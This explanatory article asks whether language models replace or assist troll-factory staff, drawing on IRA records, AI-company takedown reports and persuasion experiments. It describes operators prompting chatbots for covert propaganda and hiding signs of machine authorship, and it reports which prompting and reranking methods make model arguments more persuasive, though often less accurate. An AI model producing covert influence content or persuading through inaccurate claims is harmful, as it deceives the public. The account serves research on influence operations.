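# Whether language models replace or assist the staff of troll factories

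## What a troll factory does and who does the work

A troll factory, or troll farm, is an organisation that employs people to run fake accounts and publish covert propaganda. It is one way to carry out an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Until about 2022, this work needed people to type large amounts of text. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write, translate, summarise and code on request, can now produce the same sort of text in seconds. Whether they replace troll factory staff or only help them depends on what tasks the staff did.

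The best-documented troll factory is the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, a private company that ran influence operations for the Russian government between 2013 and 2018, according to the University of Melbourne's *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023). Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large state catering contracts, funded the agency and said in 2023 that he had founded it.

### The Internet Research Agency in figures

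Most accounts give the agency 400 employees. That number seems to come from Russian newspaper reports of early 2015, when Ludmila Savchuk, an activist who had taken a job there to expose it, leaked documents to the local press. Global Voices (2015) relayed a figure of over 400 in English. Adrian Chen took 400 from a Russian newspaper for a New York Times Magazine article, which StopFake republished, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence took it from Chen, so the three are hardly independent. The committee also quotes another former employee, who remembered 300 to 400 people, and American prosecutors spoke only of "hundreds". Nobody has published a payroll, but 400 is a fair estimate for 2015.

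There is better evidence about the work aimed at the United States. In February 2018 a US grand jury charged thirteen Russians and three companies in an indictment that the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* printed in full. Prosecutors alleged that by about July 2016 more than eighty employees worked on the "translator project", the department that dealt with the United States. None of the accused stood trial, so these remain allegations, but the special counsel Robert Mueller's later report for the U.S. Department of Justice draws on the agency's own emails and files and largely agrees. If the agency still had about 400 employees, about four in five worked on something else. Former staff mostly described posts for Russian readers about domestic politics and the war in Ukraine.

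The agency grew from seven departments in 2013 to eighteen by 2014, including finance, human resources, graphics, analytics, search-engine optimisation, a department for internet forums, one for the blogging site LiveJournal and two night shifts. Savchuk worked from nine in the morning to nine at night, two days on and two days off. Over each pair of shifts she had to write five political posts, ten non-political ones and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts, which comes to one item every seven to nine minutes. Chen's article on StopFake is clear that this quota covered two shifts, though the Senate committee's version can be read as covering one. Other leaked documents from 2014 set targets of fifty comments a day on news articles, or of running ten Twitter accounts and posting fifty tweets a day.

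People often misquote the budget. Prosecutors put it at more than 73 million roubles a month, about $1.25 million, by September 2016. That money funded all of Project Lakhta, the wider programme to which the agency belonged, which also targeted Russia, Ukraine and the European Union and ran its own news sites. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent David Holt (2018) put the project's actual spending at about $12 million for 2016 and $12.2 million for 2017. None of these figures shows how much went to the American operation alone.

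Savchuk earned 41,000 roubles a month, then worth $777, and the English-language trolls could earn up to 65,000. The newspaper that counted 400 staff in 2015 put the budget at at least 20 million roubles a month. Paying 400 people Savchuk's wage would have cost 16.4 million, so if the staff count and budget are roughly right, wages took about four-fifths of the budget.

### The jobs inside an operation

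The agency's work can be divided into six tasks: choosing aims, writing, making and running accounts, reaching an audience, supervising, and reporting to whoever pays. Department names don't reliably show who did each task.

Managers and analysts chose the aims. A strategy paper from May 2014 gave the goal for the United States as spreading distrust of the candidates and of the political system in general. The following month, two employees who had lied on their visa applications toured nine states for three weeks, and an intelligence report on the trip was later circulated among managers. In 2016, staff posing as Americans talked to an activist in Texas, who advised them to concentrate on "purple" states, which either party could win. After that, they regularly used the term when planning their work.

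Each morning the operators (people who work on an influence operation, whether employed, contracted or hired by the task) received "technical tasks", which consisted of a news item, some information about it and the conclusion that readers should reach. According to Holt, in August 2017 staff on the American side read a large number of US news articles, summarised them, worked out a line to take on each and recorded approval before assigning the message to the people who would post it. Much of the writing job was therefore reading, summarising and translating. The results were often bad. Former employees told Chen of posts full of errors in grammar and logic, and management held grammar classes. Management also penalised anyone it caught copying earlier posts, which made the work expensive because someone had to word each post afresh.

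Running accounts was partly a separate job from writing content. The indictment names one employee who researched and drafted content and others who posted, monitored and updated it through personas. A persona is an invented identity with a name, a history and a manner of writing. Savchuk ran three on LiveJournal, including a fortune-teller who gave advice on relationships and weight loss and occasionally predicted glory for Vladimir Putin. The American desk worked to US time zones and kept a list of US holidays, and the IT department rented servers in the United States to hide the staff's location. Facebook eventually found 470 of the agency's accounts, and Twitter found 3,814.

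*Troll Factories* (Linvill and Warren, 2020) sorts the agency's known Twitter accounts into five types. Right Trolls and Left Trolls posed as partisans, News Feeds posed as local news services, Hashtag Gamers joined in Twitter's word games, and Fearmongers spread reports of invented emergencies. Behaviour was consistent within each type and differed between types, as on a production line. Some types also take more skill to run than others. A News Feed account can largely relay real headlines, which a simple program could do in 2015, but whoever runs a convincing Left Troll has to know what American activists are angry about that week and how they talk about it.

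To reach an audience, the agency bought more than 3,500 Facebook advertisements for about $100,000 and sent press releases to over thirty media outlets for a single New York rally. Its staff wrote privately to the administrators of real political groups. Using false personas, they also paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress up as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform. This is astroturfing, which means faking spontaneous public support or anger, though the people on the street were real and did not know whom they were working for. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* treats such outsiders as part of an operation's workforce, even if they are unaware of their role or do not share its goals. On that definition, counts of the agency's staff understate its workforce, because they have never included these people.

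Facebook told Congress that it had delivered the agency's posts directly to about 29 million people and that, with sharing, about 126 million may have had one in their feed. Both figures count what Facebook displayed, so they don't show how many people read the posts or believed them.

Managers watched the rooms by CCTV, handed out bonuses and fines, and had reviewers check whether posts sounded American. In 2016, one reviewer told the employee running the Facebook group "Secured Borders" that the group was not attacking Clinton enough. The account staff sent management weekly figures on views, likes and shares, which management presented to Prigozhin at the offices of his company, Concord. The chief accountant sent Concord a budget roughly every month, and Concord sent back payments labelled as software support.

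### Trolls for hire

The Internet Research Agency had a single paymaster, while smaller outfits took work from several clients. Platon Mamatov told Chen that between 2008 and 2013 he ran a troll farm in the Urals with 20 to 40 workers, mostly students and young mothers. He said it served Kremlin contacts and local and regional authorities. He thought there were scores of similar businesses and thousands of people in the trade, though he admitted he did not know how many.

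The Philippine market is better studied. Architects of Networked Disinformation, a 2018 report by the media scholars Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes, draws on interviews with people who worked in it and describes a hierarchy like an advertising agency's. Strategists from advertising and public relations designed the campaigns, taking on political clients alongside their ordinary ones. Influencers with large followings, many of them anonymous, spread the messages first. Below them, low-paid operators of fake accounts posted and commented to a daily quota. The strategists and the operators had different skills and pay, and often different employers, so a tool that writes comments threatens the operators' jobs but not the strategists'.

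### What software already did

Bots already did much of the repetition. A bot is an account that posts by program, without a person approving each post. According to Mueller's report for the U.S. Department of Justice, the agency used both people and bots on Twitter. Employees ran individual personas, which published original content and talked to real users, while a separate network of bots amplified existing material. This amplification made what people had written look popular. Twitter also counted more than 50,000 automated accounts linked to Russia that tweeted about the 2016 election, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. That figure covers Russia-linked automation in general, so it doesn't measure the size of the agency's own network.

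Some accounts are hybrids, run partly by a person and partly by software. Researchers used to call these cyborgs. Project Lakhta's budgets for the first half of 2018 include rented software for managing Twitter posts and gaining followers, which suggests that it ran hybrid accounts. So does the output of one of its personas, a supposed Trump supporter named @CovfefeNationUS, which posted or reposted more than 23,000 messages around November and December 2017. That averages about 380 a day over two full months, far above any quota that former employees remembered, and it is hard to believe that someone posted them all by hand.

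Commercial operators took this further. In 2022, journalists posing as clients secretly filmed Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors, and they exposed it the following February. Its main product was AIMS, a program that the group said controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles on several platforms, some with a payment card or an email history to make them look real. That number comes from a sales pitch and may be inflated. But the reporters did see the software working, and it let a user control many fake profiles from one screen, a job for which the Internet Research Agency had used rooms full of staff.

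Planners also had tools. According to Chen's article, the office of a senior Kremlin official had a system named Prism, which monitored public sentiment across 60 million online sources.

These programs could schedule, copy, count and repeat. They could not write text, apart from crude templates that shuffled stock phrases, or sustain an argument with a stranger, so the troll factory had to hire people to do both.

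### What language models add

An LLM is trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It can write forty different comments on the same news story, in forty voices and several languages, whereas older software would have posted one comment forty times. It can also do the reading and summarising that took up much of the American desk's day.

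An AI agent is an LLM connected to software tools so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. It might read the replies to a post, decide which to answer, publish the answers and record the results without a person stepping in each time. This makes a large difference to a troll factory, which may no longer need staff to paste the model's text into accounts.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model on machines they control. A company that hosts its own model can investigate suspicious use and close the customer's account, and much of what the public knows about propagandists' use of AI comes from these investigations. When an operator runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the model's maker has no record of that use to investigate.

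### The Breakout Scale

Output is easy to count and says little about effect. Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, proposed sorting operations by how far they travel beyond their own accounts. The scale has six categories:

1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
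3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media altogether, and mainstream news outlets amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It sets off a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

By these definitions, the Internet Research Agency's American work reached Category Five, because US political figures retweeted its content, and arguably Category Six, because people attended street rallies it had organised. The upper categories depend on journalists, politicians and members of the public, none of whom the agency employed.

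Nimmo designed the scale to work with evidence that researchers can observe while an operation is running, and it does that well. It measures spread, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, raises a different problem, that some operations are not meant to go viral. Its example is a network of fake personas that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in April 2025. The network promoted political narratives for paying clients, and Anthropic argued that researchers need to measure how such personas build relationships and how far they work their way into a community. A patient operation like this could score a one or a two on the scale and still matter to the few hundred people it befriended.

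### Replacement, assistance or neither

People who study these operations give three different answers about what LLMs do to the workforce.

One view is that language models replace troll factory staff. In *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, Swed and Giemza argue that a few operators managing AI agents can now do the work of several teams. Researchers who warn of coordinated swarms of AI personas expect something similar. Swed and Giemza describe what the technology allows, but offer no data from an operation that has cut its staff this way.

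Another view is that language models assist troll factory staff. Its main proponents are investigators at AI companies, especially OpenAI, who keep finding people using chatbots to draft, translate and correct material for campaigns they still run themselves.

Sceptics such as Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that little would change, because false and slanted content had always been plentiful and the shortage was of readers' attention.

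These answers conflict less than they seem to, because each fits some jobs better than others. Swed and Giemza are mostly discussing writing content and running accounts, while the sceptics are discussing reaching an audience. A single verdict on the whole troll factory would hide this difference, so the test has to apply to one job at a time.

Software replaces staff when it does their job and they are no longer needed for it. It assists them when it speeds up or improves a job that they still direct, check or finish. A writer who reads each post before it goes out is being assisted, even if a model lets them produce ten times as many. The model has replaced the writers if posts go out without anyone reading them and the operation keeps no writers in reserve, even if a manager still picks the topics.

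A fall in staff numbers doesn't by itself show that language models replaced people, since troll factories also lose staff to sanctions, exposure and funders who lose interest. Steady staff numbers don't rule out replacement either, because former writers may have moved on to checking or to running accounts. An operation that starts after 2022 with three people and never hires a writer is harder to classify, because nobody there lost a job to a model. It still counts as replacement for the job of writing, since a model does work that used to take a roomful of staff.

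## Writing posts and articles with language models

In influence operations that use chatbots, an operator now typically gives the model a theme, a language and a quantity. The model returns a batch of comments or a whole article. Someone selects from the output or edits it, and then a person or a program posts the text.

### From prompt to post

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a typical case. The operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They prompted in Chinese for short English comments that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and sounded as if ordinary Americans had written them. Another Chinese network ordered comments in bulk, specifying the number, a character limit and a colloquial tone. It also requested text in Italian,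 in Japanese and in the traditional Chinese characters that Taiwanese readers use.

An operator who does not know English can use a language model to write posts and articles in English. The model does the work of a native-language writer and a translator, and most of the work of a copy editor. The Internet Research Agency had to employ people for these jobs. The model also produces new wording for every post.

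Operators can also be far from their audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Trolling Stone", a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The campaign still needed people, but few of them had to speak Spanish. Russian-speaking users had ChatGPT translate articles about the case into Argentinian Spanish, and other accounts in the network generated comments to post under the articles. One user in Pakistan, part of a for-hire business, prompted in English and had instructions to make each fake account post 20 times a day. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan.

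Earlier results were worse. OpenAI (2024) named one Russian network "Bad Grammar" partly because it kept posting ungrammatical English, even though it used OpenAI's models to write its Telegram comments. Models also refuse some requests. ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for the data-centre campaign, so the campaign's operators had to write their own, find another model or give up.

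### DCWeekly before and after

The best evidence of what changes when an influence operation uses a language model comes from DCWeekly.org, a Russian operation's site that looked like an American news outlet and had invented journalists. It published fabricated stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, among a constant supply of ordinary news. One false story, that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, and members of the US Congress repeated it. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site in December 2023.

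Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected a nearly complete record of the site before that exposure and analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. They traced every story published before 20 September to one of a few other sites, mostly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had copied each story word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. From that date the wording was new and searches for it found nothing, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched an article that another outlet had published the same day. One story from 20 September ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. The change in wording would be enough to date the switch to a language model even without this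 notice.

Daily output then rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate conservative. They couldn't rule out other changes at the same time, such as in the number of people working on the site.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers fitted a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics. They calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which the paper describes as "almost twice". This means that individual articles mixed more topics on average. A site could cover more subjects without raising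 this average if each new article kept to a single topic.

The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. Before the switch, the operators needed English articles that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could have the model add the slant to a Fox News report or to a Russian report it had translated. A separate classifier scored how much each article was about a given subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. War reporting explains only part of this, since the increase remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Ukraine and Israel.

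To measure the effect on readers, the researchers showed Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site had copied and ten that it published after the switch, and analysed 880 responses. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible with both kinds. These results agree with laboratory experiments on machine-written propaganda. The comparison was also fairly demanding, because professional partisan writers wrote the copied articles.

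Those writers worked for other outlets, so DCWeekly had no writing staff for a model to replace. The model did rewriting and translation that the site had never had staff for, and some of an editor's work. In a few articles the model left notes about its instructions, such as to be cynical about NATO or favour Donald Trump. Others included a score for the source article's importance, such as 75 for a Fox News story on alleged abuses at the US tax authority. Wack and colleagues could not tell whether the scores alone determined what was published or a person used them as advice. An editor who read each article would have deleted these notes, so at least some articles were published unread.

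### No Bell

The operation that OpenAI named "No Bell" took more care. It centred on one ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user produced long commentary articles and social media posts about African politics. The user mostly prompted in English but sometimes pasted instructions in Russian from someone they described as their manager, along with edits and detailed feedback on the drafts. One article argued that the president of Angola deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the purpose was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

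The user also tried to hide the model's role. They asked for text in the style of a human journalist and without em dashes, which many readers now take as a sign of machine writing. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had garbled the text by deleting the dashes from ChatGPT's version.

Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. He does not seem to exist, and his photograph matches one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles, though it does not claim that ChatGPT wrote them all. Code for Africa, an investigative group, confirmed 42 of them and traced 77 publications on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Its findings appeared in *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026) in Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper that had itself published Godsin and removed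 his articles after Code for Africa contacted it. In South Africa, the Sunday Independent had already retracted a Godsin story about secret American aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town.

Russia was using invented writers in Africa before ChatGPT existed. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026) dates the practice to 2021 at the latest and lists 44 suspected fake journalists and experts, whose articles or quotations appeared on 138 websites. People almost certainly wrote the earliest of these articles. In No Bell, one person prompted a model to write drafts and another corrected them. This counts as assistance if the test is whether somebody still checks the text, though it probably took fewer hours than writing from scratch. Nobody has established how many writers the older personas needed.

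### The International Burke Institute

ChatGPT had a smaller role in the campaign around the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says that operators in Russia used the chatbot mainly to write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram advertising the institute's articles. They prompted in Russian, usually asked for English text, and told the model to remove any linguistic sign of their origin. They also had it write replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute.

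OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from work already on the internet, some of it under the wrong author's name. The site credited a Migration Policy Institute article to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. Kate Hooper is one of its real authors, and the site changed the credit to her after the exposure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had nothing to do with it. The institute behind the site says it is a legitimate think tank.

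The operators had little reason to generate scholarship because they could copy real research for free. But they needed original text for the site's "sovereignty index", which rated countries in a way that flattered Russia, and for polemical reports on countries such as France and Germany. One article on Germany mentions "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call an alliance of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition, so this is almost certainly an uncorrected machine translation. OpenAI says its models did not produce the site's articles or country reports, but it can only check its own models, so other companies' models may have produced them.

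Two operations from October 2026 show the same mixture of methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an Iranian network that planted articles under false bylines. The network used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people to do research for it. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), these recruits seem to have produced much of what the centre published, without knowing who employed them. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents but still took on staff for original research.

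### Telegram comments that nobody reads first

Operators pay far less attention to short comments than to articles. *Digital occupation* (2025) is a joint study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and OpenMinds, a company that works for governments against foreign propaganda. It covers Telegram, a messaging app with public channels that many people in occupied Ukraine rely on for news. The researchers identified 3,634 automated accounts, mainly because they posted unusually often or repeated each other's comments. Between January 2024 and April 2025, these accounts left 316,790 comments in channels associated with the occupied territories, of which 106,598, or about a third, were unique. Some comments praised Russia, some attacked Ukraine, and others were neutral, such as general laments about war.

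DFRLab inferred the use of AI from the comments' style and did not count how many a model had written. Many comments were grammatical but absurd in context, or oddly formal, and a few were accidentally anti-Russian. The researchers concluded that a model was rewording set messages and that nobody proofread the results. Bots also reposted many comments unchanged, including 103 copies of a single warning about world war.

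By the Moldovan election campaign of 2025, there was much less copying. An OpenMinds analysis republished by Kyiv Post found that 462 bots left 62,229 comments on Moldovan channels between 1 July and 15 September, and that 95% of the comments were unique. The two studies looked at different countries and largely different accounts, so the rise in unique comments from a third to 95% shows only roughly how fast copying declined. dev.ua's *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, describes the newer system. Software watches for new posts, matches each one to a topic on a list and publishes comments adapted to it, with very little human involvement. The main difficulty is teaching the software which message suits which post.

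Bots sometimes post absurd or excessive comments. When a local channel reported rain in the Moldovan town of Comrat, bots wrote all 13 comments under the report, and several blamed President Maia Sandu for the weather. On 13 September, a single account left 2,815 comments under one post about her visit to Italy. These errors suggest that nobody was monitoring the output.

The Moldovan bots are the strongest case of language models replacing human writers. They averaged about 800 comments a day. Ludmila Savchuk's quota at the Internet Research Agency worked out at 75 to 100 comments a shift, on top of her posts, so the same output would have needed eight to eleven people working every day. One of the accounts that DFRLab tracked posted 1,391 comments on a single day in May 2024, one every 36 seconds, and fitted them to the conversations it joined. It spread them over 65 channels and chats,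 and only 29 of the comments went to channels from the occupied territories. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the agency's output during the 2016 US election at almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height, but those pieces included blogs and memes, which take longer to make than a one-line comment.

### Whether cheap text means more text

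DCWeekly posted more text when it used language models, as people often expect of operations now that text is so easy to produce. But *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies' summary of its 2026 analysis, says that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X have halved their posting since 2024 and are probably using AI to improve their posts. Two Six Technologies is an American company that sells software for running and countering information campaigns.

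Two Six Technologies trained six machine-learning models, one each for Russia and China in each of three years. The models were used to find accounts that share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, do not admit to a government link, and either post automatically or misrepresent who runs them. On average, 86% of the accounts the models flagged were of this kind, and the models found 83% of all such accounts. The fuller version, *Russian and Chinese malign influence actors are working smarter*, reports that the median pro-Russian account went from 121 posts a day in 2024 to 53 in 2026. The company calls this a 47% drop, but its figures give 56%. The median for pro-Chinese accounts fell from 45 to 17, entirely after 2025.

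These figures are for a typical account, but the number of pro-Chinese accounts active in the sample week also rose by 62%, from 5,835 in 2025 to 9,465 in 2026. Multiplying the number of accounts by the median suggests that total posting still fell by almost two-fifths, though this estimate is crude because the median doesn't reflect how much the busiest accounts post.

A bigger difficulty is that most of these posts involve no writing. In 2026 only 10% of posts from the whole group contained original content, so the fall could be mostly a fall in reposts. Among a small set of pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers, the share was 72%. Both figures are from the same year, so they can't show whether originality has risen. The languages and images are better evidence of AI use. The median pro-Russian account used two languages in 2024 and six in 2026, and the share of original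 pro-Russian posts with images more than quadrupled. Two Six Technologies infers that AI did the translating, which is plausible, but it did not observe this directly.

The analysis also begins in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it has no baseline from before language models. It leaves out accounts that never mention Russia, Ukraine or China and short-lived accounts made for one story. It also leaves out most accounts that only comment on other people's posts, which would include most bots like those on Telegram. The company has a commercial interest in concluding that quality now matters more than quantity, since it recommends its own product for making high-quality campaigns quickly.

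Even so, the finding for X is believable and does not contradict the others. X suspends accounts that post like machines, which gives operators a reason to slow down even if they can produce text easily. DCWeekly ran its own website and had no such limit. On Telegram, operators replaced the accounts they lost. In September 2024, 124 of the accounts that DFRLab tracked stopped on the same day, and 159 new ones were active within three days.

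### What people still do

People still decide what the text should argue. The operators of the Chinese network that ordered comments in bulk also wanted cartoons about American trade policy, and OpenAI found that they told ChatGPT to draw Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Even the largely automatic Telegram bots seem to have had someone directing them, since they regularly praised Russia's fight against corruption but almost stopped mentioning it around Vladimir Putin's re-election in March 2024.

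Judging how a phrase sounds to local readers is harder to hand over to a language model. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign went ahead anyway, using a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont". In November, accounts began posting the same memes with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. OpenAI thinks the same operators corrected it, and presumably somebody who knew Japanese well had noticed that the first version sounded unnatural.

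This sort of checking needs someone who knows the language, but an operation that prompts in Russian or Chinese can now do without such a person. An operator who can't write good English also has trouble spotting bad English. One of the Telegram channels connected with the Burke Institute campaign posed as an American news outlet called American Observer, and its profile promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

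## How persuasive machine-written propaganda is

A troll factory loses little by replacing its writers with a model if readers respond to the model's text much as they did to the writers'. Wack and colleagues found that DCWeekly's generated articles were about as persuasive as its copied ones. Other researchers have compared models with working propagandists, members of the public and champion debaters.

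### GPT-3 against real propaganda

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, and the researchers rejected drafts only if they were too long or too short.

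In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took a survey covering six topics. Each respondent first gave an opinion on the main claims of four topics without reading about them, then read one article on each of the other two. The opinions given without reading served as the control.

| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
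| GPT-3's articles, unedited | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus those that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from a better prompt | 52.7% |

Unedited GPT-3 text was therefore about five-sixths as persuasive as real propaganda. But the real propaganda was not especially good. Only 38.7% of its readers found it trustworthy, and about half thought it was well written. GPT-3's text did at least as well on both measures.

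### What an editor adds

The 45.6% figure reflects simple curation, in which someone read all 18 articles and threw out two that never made the intended claim. This required careful reading in English but no writing. It left a gap of less than two points between GPT-3 and the original propaganda, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Improving the prompt took a little more skill. The original propaganda contained typos and grammar mistakes, so the researchers corrected the example articles and stated the claim in plain English, as a fluent English speaker working for the propagandists might have done.

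The 52.7% figure is harder to interpret because it uses only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic, as identified by the survey itself. An editor choosing without those results would do worse, though an operation that tested its drafts on readers first might come close.

In each case a person worked on the instructions or chose among the outputs, and GPT-3 wrote the articles. This is assistance, but an operation organised this way would need fewer people, because one person can check far more articles than they can write.

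GPT-3 is long obsolete, and a current model would rarely write a 200-word article that fails to make the intended point, so the kind of curation that helped in 2021 probably adds less now.

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested curation more directly, although with models from 2022. Some participants read a message that GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 had written about a smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. Others read one that an earlier participant had picked from five such drafts. Across the two topics, the picked messages shifted opinion by 0.9 points more on a scale from 0 to 100, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). That gain is small, but it would be useful if real, because the messages overall shifted opinion by only two to four points. The people choosing were survey participants, and a professional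 editor might choose better.

Messages that members of the public wrote from scratch did about as well as machine-written ones that nobody had hand-picked. This was the usual result for several years. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including the two above, with 17,422 participants in total, and found practically no difference between models and people. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in those studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

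### Models that argue back

Most articles and comments from a troll factory address the reader once, but a language model can also hold a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured each model's effect as the difference in final agreement between its users and a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

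The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and a conversation with the newer GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than its message. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the change. These figures are not comparable with the 23-point effect of the Iranian and Russian articles, because Goldstein and colleagues counted the people who agreed with a claim that few had heard before, while this study measured the average change in opinion on familiar political questions.

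Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply instructing it to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts based on moral appeals or sympathetic listening did worse than the simple instruction.

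Persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, but these were less often true in the most persuasive conditions. A model rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when the prompt called for facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. Yet telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, so an editor could probably correct them without making the propaganda less effective.

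In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) argues that language models suit influence operations well because such operations need only a large supply of plausible-sounding claims. He also expects professionals to prefer open-weight models.

Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, can be made as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, Llama wrote at least twelve replies and the second model chose one. This raised Llama's effect on people's views from about 6 points to about 9.

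The second model did an editor's job by choosing the best of several drafts at every turn of a live conversation. It added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. A human editor would also gain little from choosing among twelve good and similar replies.

### Models against skilled persuaders

By 2026, models were much more persuasive than people in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They matched 6,923 people with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The three experiments on British policy questions gave the following results, in points on the same kind of scale.

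| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and had a chance at a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the model would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about a point was not statistically significant, and the model still beat them by 4.1 points.

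Speed explains most of the difference. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the model sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the model to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and it tied with the coached debaters. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text, which a troll factory's staff would do.

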